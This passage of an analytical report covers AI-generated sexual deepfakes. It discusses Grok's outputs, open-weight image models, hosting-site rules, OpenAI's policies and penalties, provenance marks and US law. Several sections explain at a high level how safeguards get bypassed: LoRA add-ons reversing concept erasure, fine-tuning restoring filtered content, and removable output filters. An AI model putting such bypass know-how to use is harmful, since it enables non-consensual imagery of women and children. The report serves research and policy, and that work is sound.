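Fontana and colleagues made the most careful measurement after the January changes. They used ten accounts to sample Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available for 50,041. An open-weight AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request sexual imagery of a real person and Grok complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. Excluding 57 in which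 the user claimed to be the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%.

The reviewer rejected 42% of the model's flags. Without that review, the published rate would have been 5.3%, which is a good reason to be wary of estimates that rely mainly on a classifier.

The true rate may also be above the narrow range of 2.94% to 3.05%, because the model may have missed more cases. The researchers tested it on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it hadn't, and reported recall of about 98%, which is what a single miss in the unflagged group would produce. If the model also missed 1% of the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations in the full collection, there would be about 470 more cases and the overall rate would be about 4%. One miss is too little evidence for a firm correction, but it makes 3% look more like a minimum than a central estimate.

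Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people, while the Center counted any picture of someone in swimwear, so the difference between their 3% and the Center's 65% doesn't show that the problem shrank by 95%. The number of pictures matters as well as the share. In late December, at least a quarter of posts that mentioned @Grok asked for an image, while in the later sample only 2.5% of conversations contained an image from Grok. These measures aren't identical either, but they suggest that far fewer people were using the feature.

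The confirmed cases involved 839 users. The nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the cases, an average of about 34 each, so suspending their accounts could have prevented that fifth, unless they opened new ones. The true numbers were presumably higher, since this was only a sample. By then @Grok made pictures only for paying subscribers, so payment, and the loss of anonymity that usually comes with it, hadn't deterred these users.

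Only 5% of the cases involved a change into swimwear, the kind of clothing X had named in its announcement. About 60% involved other or more general requests to make clothing more revealing. This is consistent with the block stopping the obvious requests and missing others with the same purpose, but there is no comparable sample from before January to confirm it.

As before, most targets were women, with 81% appearing feminine. The researchers' model labelled 23% of targets as private individuals, but this share is very uncertain because the model assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time. In July, Mindgard used yet another method to get sexual pictures from Grok in a test.

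### Which safeguards should have come first

xAI let people edit strangers' photographs and publish the results in April 2025, and restricted sexual edits of real people nine months later. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the companies could probably have prevented the harm, at comparable cost, by building strong safeguards before launch.

The Center's estimate of 3 million images runs from December 29, the day after X Corp. started its crisis protocol, to January 8, the day of the first technical restrictions. Throughout that period, therefore, the companies knew of the problem and were relying mainly on searches, removals and account penalties.

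Removal was also incomplete. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and Engadget reports that some images remained available at their direct addresses after X removed the posts. Others can copy a public image within seconds, so moderation after posting comes too late for the victim. A product that posts automatically therefore needs a working output filter before it opens.

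OpenAI had already set a stricter default for Sora 2, which required real people to opt in to being depicted. Reality Defender soon bypassed this rule, so a strict default doesn't guarantee safety, but it prevents ordinary users from causing harm just by asking.

The episode is much less informative about which safeguard to add next. xAI introduced the paywall and the first block on the same day, while governments were threatening bans and moderators were suspending accounts. No group of users kept the old version, so nobody can separate the effects of these measures and pressures. xAI could learn more by running a fixed set of past requests through each safeguard in turn, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

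None of these studies measured over-refusal. A block on revealing clothing might stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue or a dancer from retouching a performance photograph. The scale of the abuse gave xAI good reason to accept such refusals in January, but a company deciding on permanent rules would want to know how common they are.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X introduced its new measures, and Indonesia did so on February 1. Fontana and colleagues began collecting their sample less than three weeks later, so both governments lifted their blocks before anyone had assessed how well the measures worked over a longer period.

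Canadian law requires consent to use personal information, and in findings published on June 11, Canada's privacy commissioner decided that this requirement covers fake pictures of identifiable people. The companies had no process for obtaining consent. They argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that users, not the companies, collect and use the personal information in prompts. The commissioner rejected this because the companies built the tool, ran it and made money from it.

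The commissioner also asked the companies to suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits and regular monitoring for deepfakes that get past the safeguards. The commissioner acknowledged the new protections but classed the complaint as unresolved, because the companies hadn't shown that the protections worked. The audits could eventually provide a failure rate for the private app and website, which outsiders lack.

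Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. It planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. On October 14 it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to the same source. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open. The investigation doesn't cover xAI, which runs the separate Grok app, because of limits in the Online Safety Act, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*.

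The European Commission opened a formal investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission appears not to have reached a decision by the end of November. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland began their own inquiries in February.

The companies say that CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery have no place on their services and that they take all reasonable steps to prevent them. Musk said on January 14 that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Even if true, this would not contradict the Center's count, which included children in swimwear. X has warned that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as those who upload it. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children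 (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

People shown in the generated images have sued the companies. Three Tennessee teenagers filed a case in March over sexual images based on pictures of them. In August, a Wyoming woman joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from her childhood photograph, according to Mullick (2026) in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*.

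Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a November 18 complaint by the founder of MuslimGirl.com. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that Grok posted sexualised pictures of her, including some that removed her hijab. She also alleges that when she reported them, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. The defendants include SpaceX, now the parent company, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). The two attorneys general allege that Musk's businesses avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, leading to a proliferation of CSAM and other non-consensual intimate imagery, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy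 mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that Spicy Mode is part of their case.

These claims are unproven. They concern xAI's decisions before launch, so the company can't answer them just by showing that users typed the prompts. What it knew at the time will matter more. xAI could cite the risk assessment's "low" rating for sexual deepfakes as evidence that it didn't expect the abuse, while the states could cite the same rating as evidence that the company had considered the danger and launched anyway.

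## Open-weight models and the sites that host them: evidence from use

xAI could restrict what Grok did for all its users because their requests ran on the company's computers. The developer of an open-weight model loses that power once people have downloaded the weights. A stricter policy or a better filter then reaches only those who choose to install it.

### What a download leaves behind

An open-weight image generator may come with an output filter, but the filter is a separate program and the generator works without it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 downloadable models whose descriptions advertised content that the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict. Of the 1,141 complete generators among them, only 45 included the Stable Diffusion safety checker, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. People who build generators for such content have a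 reason to omit the filter, so ordinary generators probably include it more often.

The other 22,806 were add-ons known as LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptations. A LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the generator's weight matrices, and B and A are two much thinner matrices that someone trains on example pictures. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With a thickness, or rank, of 16, B and A together contain only 96,000. The add-on is a small file that anyone can load alongside the generator to reproduce, for example, a drawing style, a cartoon character or the face of a particular woman.

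Add-ons can undo concept erasure by the same arithmetic. In the invented example of Unified Concept Editing, the developer changed a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so that "nude" became "person". Adding a correction with rows (0, −1) and (0, 1), which has a rank of just 1, restores the original matrix. In a real generator, training can only approximate the correction, but that may be enough to bring the concept back.

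Further training can also teach a model what its developer filtered out of the training data. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Wan, an open-weight video generator that can be fine-tuned to produce sexual videos even though its developers reported removing all inappropriate content from its training data.

### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted downloadable models made to depict real people, mainly on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024 it hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", 80% of them LoRAs, and users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. Some needed as few as 20 photographs of the person to train, and one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

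The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds. More than 2,000 of these variants depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom were women.

The models average about 430 downloads each, but downloads don't show how many pictures people made, since someone might never use a model they downloaded or might make thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how many of the models would produce nudity. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags are a poor guide to intent, because Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders good reason to avoid explicit labels.

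That ban covered the pictures on Civitai's pages but not the models, so an uploader could comply by choosing a modest preview image. Civitai also put a notice on some "bounties", which are users' requests for a model of a real person. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), the notice allowed only work-safe, non-commercial pictures and offered the person a way to request removal. The removal option helps only people who know that the bounty exists.

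Hugging Face had a stricter rule that banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. The researchers still found almost 200 models of real people there, and no mention of consent in any description they examined.

### Payment companies and Civitai's new rules

Civitai tightened its rules in 2025, largely because of pressure from payment companies. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped uploaders from earning money from real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

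On May 22 Civitai went further and announced that it would remove all models and pictures based on real people, even harmless ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) says the site had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* adds that the site also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. Civitai was due to stop taking credit cards the next day anyway, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

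Payment companies can act quickly because a hosting site may not survive without income. But their demands also covered lawful fiction about consenting adults. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, came under the same pressure and restricted pornography in general as well as depictions of celebrities. A law against non-consensual images could have been much narrower, and a court could have reviewed it.

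### What changed after the ban

The ban probably made models of real people much harder to find. Wang and colleagues searched eight hosting sites, with data up to May 2026, and found 935 models that offered a real person's likeness. Civitai alone had 34,439 "Celebrity" models at the end of 2024. The two searches used different methods, and the later one relied on a limited set of keywords, so the ban can't account for the whole difference. But a gap that large probably also reflects a real fall in openly labelled models.

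But users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still there more than a week after that report. If all of them came from the "Celebrity" collection, they would be about 15% of it.

Archive sites also keep models available after platforms remove them. One archive in Wang and colleagues' study listed 8,318 models with prohibited or restricted content, including 997 (12%) that Civitai had already removed. The researchers describe a sudden migration to the archive on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. But the archive may have imported the models in bulk itself, since every model they found there was a copy from another site.

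The same study reports that Civitai received almost as many new models of this kind in May 2025 (446) as in April (451). These totals are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because the ban came near the end of May and covered only a small part of what the researchers counted. The totals also exclude any models that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected their data.

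*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies that looked for effects of Civitai's ban on the communities that make sexual deepfakes. It analysed 282,154 posts from a 4chan discussion that ran from June to November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which the paper interprets as a possible sign that sharing had moved there from Civitai. But the data begin after the ban, so the study can't compare activity before and after. One user complained of being unable to find models of two particular women since Civitai's change, which suggests that the ban had some effect.

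*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) does have a comparison with earlier activity. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other forum categories that tracked the category of interest before the change:

gap = y − Σ w_j y_j

Here y is the weekly number of posts in the category, y_j is the number in comparison category j, and w_j is that comparison category's weight. If the mixture matches y well, the gap between them after the change estimates the effect.

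On one site, "AI-generated" posts rose by about 103 a week more than the mixture predicted. When the researchers repeated the calculation for the comparison categories, none showed as strong a departure, which gives a p-value of 1 in 51. Posts labelled "Fakes" showed no significant change. The rise is evidence against a general decline in AI-made sexual content, but some of those posts may have shown invented people.

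The effects of Civitai's ban are also hard to separate from those of other events. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed on May 4, 2025, and the United States passed the Take It Down Act that month. Users moving to a surviving site could have increased the number of posts there even if total activity fell.

### From celebrities to a single photograph

Banning models of named people does little to protect someone whose photograph a general editing tool can alter. Cui and colleagues found signs of this in 41 days of posts on 4chan's Adult Requests board, from January to March 2026. Of the 24,105 sexual images and videos they classed as AI-made and non-consensual, 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities, as did 60.3% of the videos alone.

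The researchers contrast this with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that the abuse has shifted towards ordinary people. Part of the difference comes from the choice of site, because some earlier studies looked at MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. Their classifier also judged celebrity status correctly in only 88 of 100 test images. Even so, ordinary people clearly make up a large share of the targets on this board.

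Open-weight models appear to have made most of the videos. A commercial detector attributed 66.5% to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, another open-weight model. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. The detector could be wrong about individual files, but Wan's lead is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the ranking.

SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because people share many SDXL add-ons for particular celebrities. For video, Wan was the most used model in both groups, and a user can start from one photograph without training a model of the person. Removing celebrity add-ons would therefore affect images of celebrities most and videos of ordinary people least.

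Not everyone who can download a model has the skill to use it. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, they counted 17,702 requests for a picture, of which only 62 (0.4%) received one. The true rate is probably higher because their software tended to miss relevant posts, but many people were evidently still asking others for pictures instead of making their own. Of 71 named users who began posting such images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught others how to make them. Those 40 may have been keener than other users to begin with, so the teaching didn't necessarily cause them to start posting.

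### Hugging Face's image editors

Hugging Face's "Spaces" remove most of the technical difficulty of running a model. They are small applications that let people use a model through their browser while Hugging Face supplies the computing power. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined the safeguards on Spaces for AI Forensics, the non-profit that had studied Grok.

They first had a language model review the code of popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generation task. Only 3% of those reviewed contained an output filter, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. A code review can miss safeguards inside the model, so the researchers also tested the models behind the most prominent image editors. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain request to undress the person, and seven of the nine complied.

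That test shows most of the leading editors lacked a basic safeguard. It doesn't establish a failure rate for other pictures or requests, because the researchers used one prompt and didn't try to get around any refusals.

They then set up image editors of their own as decoys. The decoys recorded each request but always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages:

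| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 790 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets of 95% of requests to undress or sexualise someone. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a filter for famous faces would have stopped very few requests.

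Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such tools because they didn't advertise the decoys as sexual. But the error message could have raised the figure by leading some users to try again. Suppose that 80 people each submitted one ordinary request and left when it failed, while 20 people each tried 11 differently worded sexual requests. Then 73% of submissions would be sexual, although only 20% of users had made a sexual request. The researchers couldn't count individual users because they recorded no account details or internet addresses, which protected users' privacy.

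The decoys measured attempts rather than completed harm, because nobody received an image to share and some of the uploaded pictures may have shown AI-generated people. An AI model classified the requests, and the report gives no accuracy figure for the researchers' manual check. Even so, hundreds of attempts in a week on unadvertised tools are strong evidence of demand.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content.

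### What companies can still control

People who use an open-weight model through a Hugging Face Space in a browser can't remove a filter from it. Hugging Face could therefore require an output filter on every public image editor it runs, even though it can't control copies on private computers. Companies that offer these models through an API could do the same. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 models from their collection on one commercial API service. Filtering hosted models is probably the clearest opportunity to reduce casual abuse, because it affects people who lack the equipment or skill to run a model themselves.

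Hosting sites can also screen models before publication. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to add models optimised for CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring evidence of consent for any model that depicts a real person. Account bans could help too, since one user uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models.

Wang and colleagues propose that sites share identifiers or hashes of the models they remove, so that a model banned on one site doesn't reappear on another. But a small change to the file would defeat an ordinary hash, and the sites would need to agree on what to remove. Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven for language models as well. It removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

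Payment companies can influence some developers as well as the hosting sites, because those developers sell their work. In Wang and colleagues' study, one group of 668 linked models advertised a service that had completed 914 paid commissions. Payment companies could cut off such sellers, but not people who give models away.

App stores can also restrict commercial "nudify" services, which charge a fee to undress people in photographs, and so can the forums where these services are advertised. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 of these apps in Apple's and Google's stores. On Reddit, two-thirds of the posts that mentioned such a service included a referral link, which could earn the poster free credits. Mentions of the most popular service fell sharply after it changed its terms so that it could cancel those credits. The drop suggests that much of the promotion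 depended on rewards, although the change in terms may not have been the only cause and some users switched to other services.

Licence terms are a weaker safeguard. A developer can forbid sexual images of real people in the licence for its weights, but to enforce the ban it has to discover the breach, identify the user and go to court. The terms are more useful against a company that openly builds a business on the model than against an anonymous person at home.

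### Weights that resist retraining

A more ambitious idea is to release weights that are hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In one general approach, the developer simulates an attacker during training and looks for weights θ that minimise:

L_useful(θ) − λ · L_harm(A(θ))

L_useful measures the model's errors on harmless pictures. A(θ) is the model after the simulated attacker has retrained it, and L_harm measures how badly that retrained model draws the prohibited concept. The developer wants L_useful to be low and L_harm to be high, and λ sets the balance between them.

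The main weakness is that the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate. A real attacker can use different pictures, train for longer or change other parts of the model. With enough data and computing power, someone could train the missing ability from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make retraining require more of both. A fair test would measure how many pictures and hours it takes to restore the concept, and compare these with the figures for an unprotected model. It would also check whether artists could still teach the protected model a new style.

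The image-model experiments described earlier offer little reassurance. The OPSD-Erase and TEA papers don't claim that their methods resist retraining, and in *No Safe Dose* a model trained on filtered data became less safe even when it was fine-tuned on apparently harmless pictures. Users can therefore weaken a safeguard by accident, so protection against deliberate retraining would not be enough.

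### The case for releasing weights

Most downloadable models aren't made for sexual deepfakes. In the hand-labelled sample from Hawkins and colleagues, 7% of Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of Flux variants depicted identifiable people, and fewer than 5% of the variants of either model openly advertised sexual content. The figure for sexual content is probably too low, for the same reason as the count from Civitai's tags, but the sample includes thousands of models with other purposes.

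In *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinić (2026) strongly criticize how people use Civitai but credit add-ons with "unprecedented creative opportunities". An illustrator can teach a generator their own style, and a film-maker can plan a violent scene without a company's filter blocking it. Someone editing family or medical photographs can keep them on a private computer.

Open weights also make independent research possible. The experiments described earlier on concept erasure, training data and system prompts needed generators that researchers could alter and compare.

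These benefits are a good argument for releasing general-purpose generators, but a much weaker one for hosting a model made to depict a named woman without her consent. A site can ban such models and still give artists and researchers what they need. The choice is harder for image-editing models, since the same model can remove a stranger from a holiday photograph or make a classmate appear naked. A developer could release the weights for research while the sites that offer the model to the public add filters. Skilled users could still misuse the model, but a teenager with a phone would no longer find an unfiltered version ready to use in a browser.

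## Platform rules: policies, consent, account penalties and legal duties

A filter checks one request or file at a time, so it can't detect whether the person in a portrait agreed to an edit, or whether the same user has made 30 similar attempts this week. A company can use rules to handle these cases by requiring proof of consent, counting a user's violations and closing the account. It can also forbid some uses of a picture outside the product. But a rule has little effect unless someone detects breaches and acts on them.

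### What OpenAI forbids

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20.

| Subject | What OpenAI forbids |
|---|---|
| Real people | Using a person's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
| Sexual content | Sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content |
| Politics | Campaigning, lobbying, election interference and discouraging people from voting |
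| Minors | CSAM, sexualising children, and exposing minors to sexual or graphic content |

The rule on likeness allows some depictions of real people. An obvious cartoon of a senator is unlikely to break it, because nobody would mistake the cartoon for a record of events. A realistic picture of an office worker in handcuffs would probably break it, unless the worker had agreed. The ban on non-consensual intimate content applies even to pictures that nobody would think were real.

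OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning partly by scale, as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", including audio and pictures, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A system that monitors the account can count how many posters a user has made, unlike a filter that checks each one separately.

OpenAI's public policy is a poor guide to what its filters will block. The policy has no general ban on sexual pictures of invented adults, yet the company's image service rejected a developer's picture of two women in leotards as sexual. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI, by contrast, banned pornography in general but allowed exceptions for purposes such as art and education. Midjourney has long banned adult content and gore.

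A company's policy is a poor guide to what its product will let through. xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of a person's likeness while Grok was posting millions of sexualised pictures. A policy is good evidence of what a company intends, and it gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, so security firms that look for failures without an invitation, as Mindgard did, could lose their accounts. The rule is reasonable in that an attacker could claim to be a tester, but much of the public evidence about OpenAI's failures comes from people it didn't invite. OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some of its rules, but this lets the company choose who tests it. A better arrangement would protect testers who follow published conditions, such as reporting a failure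 privately before publicising it.

### Consent in Sora, from launch to closure

OpenAI launched the Sora app on September 30, 2025, with an unusually detailed consent system. Users who wanted to appear in videos made a one-time video and audio recording, which the app used to check their identity and capture their face and voice. They could let everyone use their likeness, limit it to people they approved, or keep it to themselves. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. Within a week, OpenAI let them add written limits, such as no political videos.

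OpenAI's opt-in rule protected living people by default, but dead people can't opt in, and OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures at launch. Users soon made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, OpenAI blocked new videos of King at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same.

Copyrighted characters also began with an opt-out rule, and familiar cartoon characters quickly filled the app. On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would get more control, closer to the opt-in rule for people. The choice of default matters most to people with few resources. A film studio can afford staff to find copies and send objections, but an independent illustrator may never learn that an app can draw their character. An opt-in rule protects both, but it also blocks some lawful parody.

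A consent rule also needs a filter that can recognise the people and characters it protects. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after he and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained.

The Sora team published an overview of these protections on March 23, 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that Sora had also raised alarms in Hollywood, but that doesn't show that safety concerns caused the closure. According to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney that would have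 brought licensed Disney characters to Sora.

Sora's app and website were due to close on April 26 and its API on September 24, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*. OpenAI urged users to download their videos first and planned to permanently delete its own copies afterwards. Civil society critics objected that people harmed by the app were left without redress. Sora's consent settings let people delete videos they appeared in from the app, but not copies that others had downloaded. Deleting the remaining data could also destroy records that a victim might need to identify who made a video.

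### Limits for teenagers

Some of Sora's rules for teenagers dealt with contact between users, which content filters don't address. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults couldn't start private conversations with teenagers, the app didn't recommend teenagers' accounts to adults, and endless scrolling was off by default for teenagers.

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can turn off image generation for the teenager. The Decoder reports that the teenager can't reverse this setting and that the parent gets an alert if the teenager unlinks the account. OpenAI has added alerts for parents when it bans a linked teenager for violent activity, according to a July 13, 2026 update to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish version of its parental controls announcement. OpenAI says these alerts are not meant to apply to fiction, gaming or discussion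 of the news.

These controls help only families that set them up, and a teenager can open a second account with a false date of birth. The company then has to estimate the user's age from other evidence, and any method of doing so will wrongly restrict some adults and miss some children.

### From a warning to a closed account

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a new series of penalties for people who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America describes how they escalate:

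1. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and points the user towards help.
2. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available.
3. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions.
4. OpenAI may finally close the account or report the user to the authorities.

Users receive the warning and the pause together, so steps 1 and 2 are a single penalty. OpenAI already reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC, and nothing in the announcement suggests a user must first receive the milder penalties.

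A mild first penalty makes sense because detection systems make mistakes. A wrongly flagged user loses a day of access instead of years of saved work. Waiting for repeated violations before imposing a harsher penalty also filters out some errors. If each innocent user had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false flag in any month, and the errors were independent, only one in a million would be falsely flagged in both of two given months. In practice, the errors won't be independent, since a social worker who writes about abuse cases every week, for example, could trigger the same mistake repeatedly. OpenAI lets users appeal, which is especially important for such users.

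A determined offender can open a new account or move to another company. OpenAI has therefore joined Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition that lets companies share signals about online child abuse. This makes it harder for offenders to start again elsewhere, but companies could also pass on a mistaken signal about an innocent person.

OpenAI might also be unable to tell who made a prohibited request when users reach its models through another company's service. Without that company's help, OpenAI might see only one large business account. Since November 20, services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models have needed OpenAI's approval.

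Techdirt reports that several people have been arrested for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases because X had reported them to NCMEC.

There is still little evidence about how well the new warnings work. OpenAI consulted two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, so the design has some basis in research. But ChatGPT's warnings were less than three weeks old in early December, which is too soon to know how many users try again after seeing one.

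Readers can rarely answer that question from companies' transparency reports, because the reports mostly count actions the company took. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. As with the hotlines' totals, the rise could reflect more users and better detection as well as more abuse.

A more useful report would follow the people who received a warning:

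repeat rate = warned users who try again / all warned users

Even this figure needs a comparison, since some people would have stopped without a warning and others will have moved to a different service. OpenAI could warn everyone but randomly assign different versions of the warning and compare their repeat rates. It could also publish the number of appeals and the share that succeeded. If 30% of appeals against 24-hour pauses succeeded, for example, the company would have good reason to review its detection rules.

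### Provenance marks

Account penalties depend on knowing who made a file, while provenance marks travel with the file and can inform people who have no connection to the company. OpenAI's image products use both C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark. In a simplified version of C2PA, the generator calculates a hash of the picture, h, adds a statement that AI made it, signs both with a secret key and attaches this record to the file. A checking program verifies the signature and recalculates the hash:

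the picture is unchanged if hash(picture) = h

If someone edits the picture but leaves the record in place, the hashes no longer match and the program can report the change. A screenshot is a new file with no record, so the program has nothing to check.

SynthID instead makes small changes to the picture itself, which are meant to survive if the metadata is lost. OpenAI adds this watermark to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and through the API. A visible watermark needs no detector, but anyone can crop it out or paint over it. Every Sora video had visible and invisible marks as well as C2PA metadata.

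A viewer who relies on a social network to read the invisible marks will see a label only if several steps succeed:

P(label shown) = P(marked) · P(mark survives) · P(network checks) · P(network displays it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If 90% of AI pictures had a mark, 60% of those marks survived, networks checked half of the surviving marks, and they displayed a label for half of the marks they found, viewers would see a label on 13.5% of the pictures. Marking every AI picture would raise that share to only 15%.

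A small test suggests that the later steps have been the weak ones. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted a Sora video with C2PA metadata on eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description, where many people wouldn't look. One video isn't enough to estimate how often the metadata survives, and the platforms may have changed since. A better audit would post hundreds of marked files, download them again, and record separately whether the mark survived and whether a viewer could see a label.

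Marks also work better against some harms than others. A label can stop a voter from believing a fake picture of a ballot raid. It does much less for a student whose classmates are sharing a sexual deepfake of them, because the picture can humiliate the student even if everyone knows AI made it.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to let people request the removal of such images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this removal requirement. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove the content and, in the words of an FTC letter, "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request.

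Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to more than a dozen large platforms, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, according to FOX 5 DC's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). On May 20, the day after the rule took effect, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered "nudify" tools. Violations can carry penalties of up to $53,088 each, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), with instructions for victims whose requests had gone unanswered. The agency appears not to have taken any company to court under the Act by early December.

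Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Act's criminal provisions. His crimes involved many victims, real and AI-generated sexual images, and threats of violence, so his sentence doesn't indicate the likely penalty for a single deepfake.

The removal rule gives victims a right they can use without hiring a lawyer, but it applies only after the harm has begun, and the victim has to find the picture. At the rate Genevieve Oh measured in early January 2026, Grok would have posted about 320,000 more sexualised images during the 48 hours allowed for removing one. A platform can meet the duty to remove "identical" copies with ordinary hashes, although perceptual hashing would also find altered copies.

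Critics of the rule worry about false or mistaken requests. A platform facing a short deadline and a large fine has good reason to remove a picture before investigating, and could take down lawful journalism or consensual adult work as a result. Reports on compliance should therefore count wrongful removals as well as missed deadlines, because otherwise a platform that removed everything on request would appear to have a perfect record.

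### Europe's ban on nudification tools

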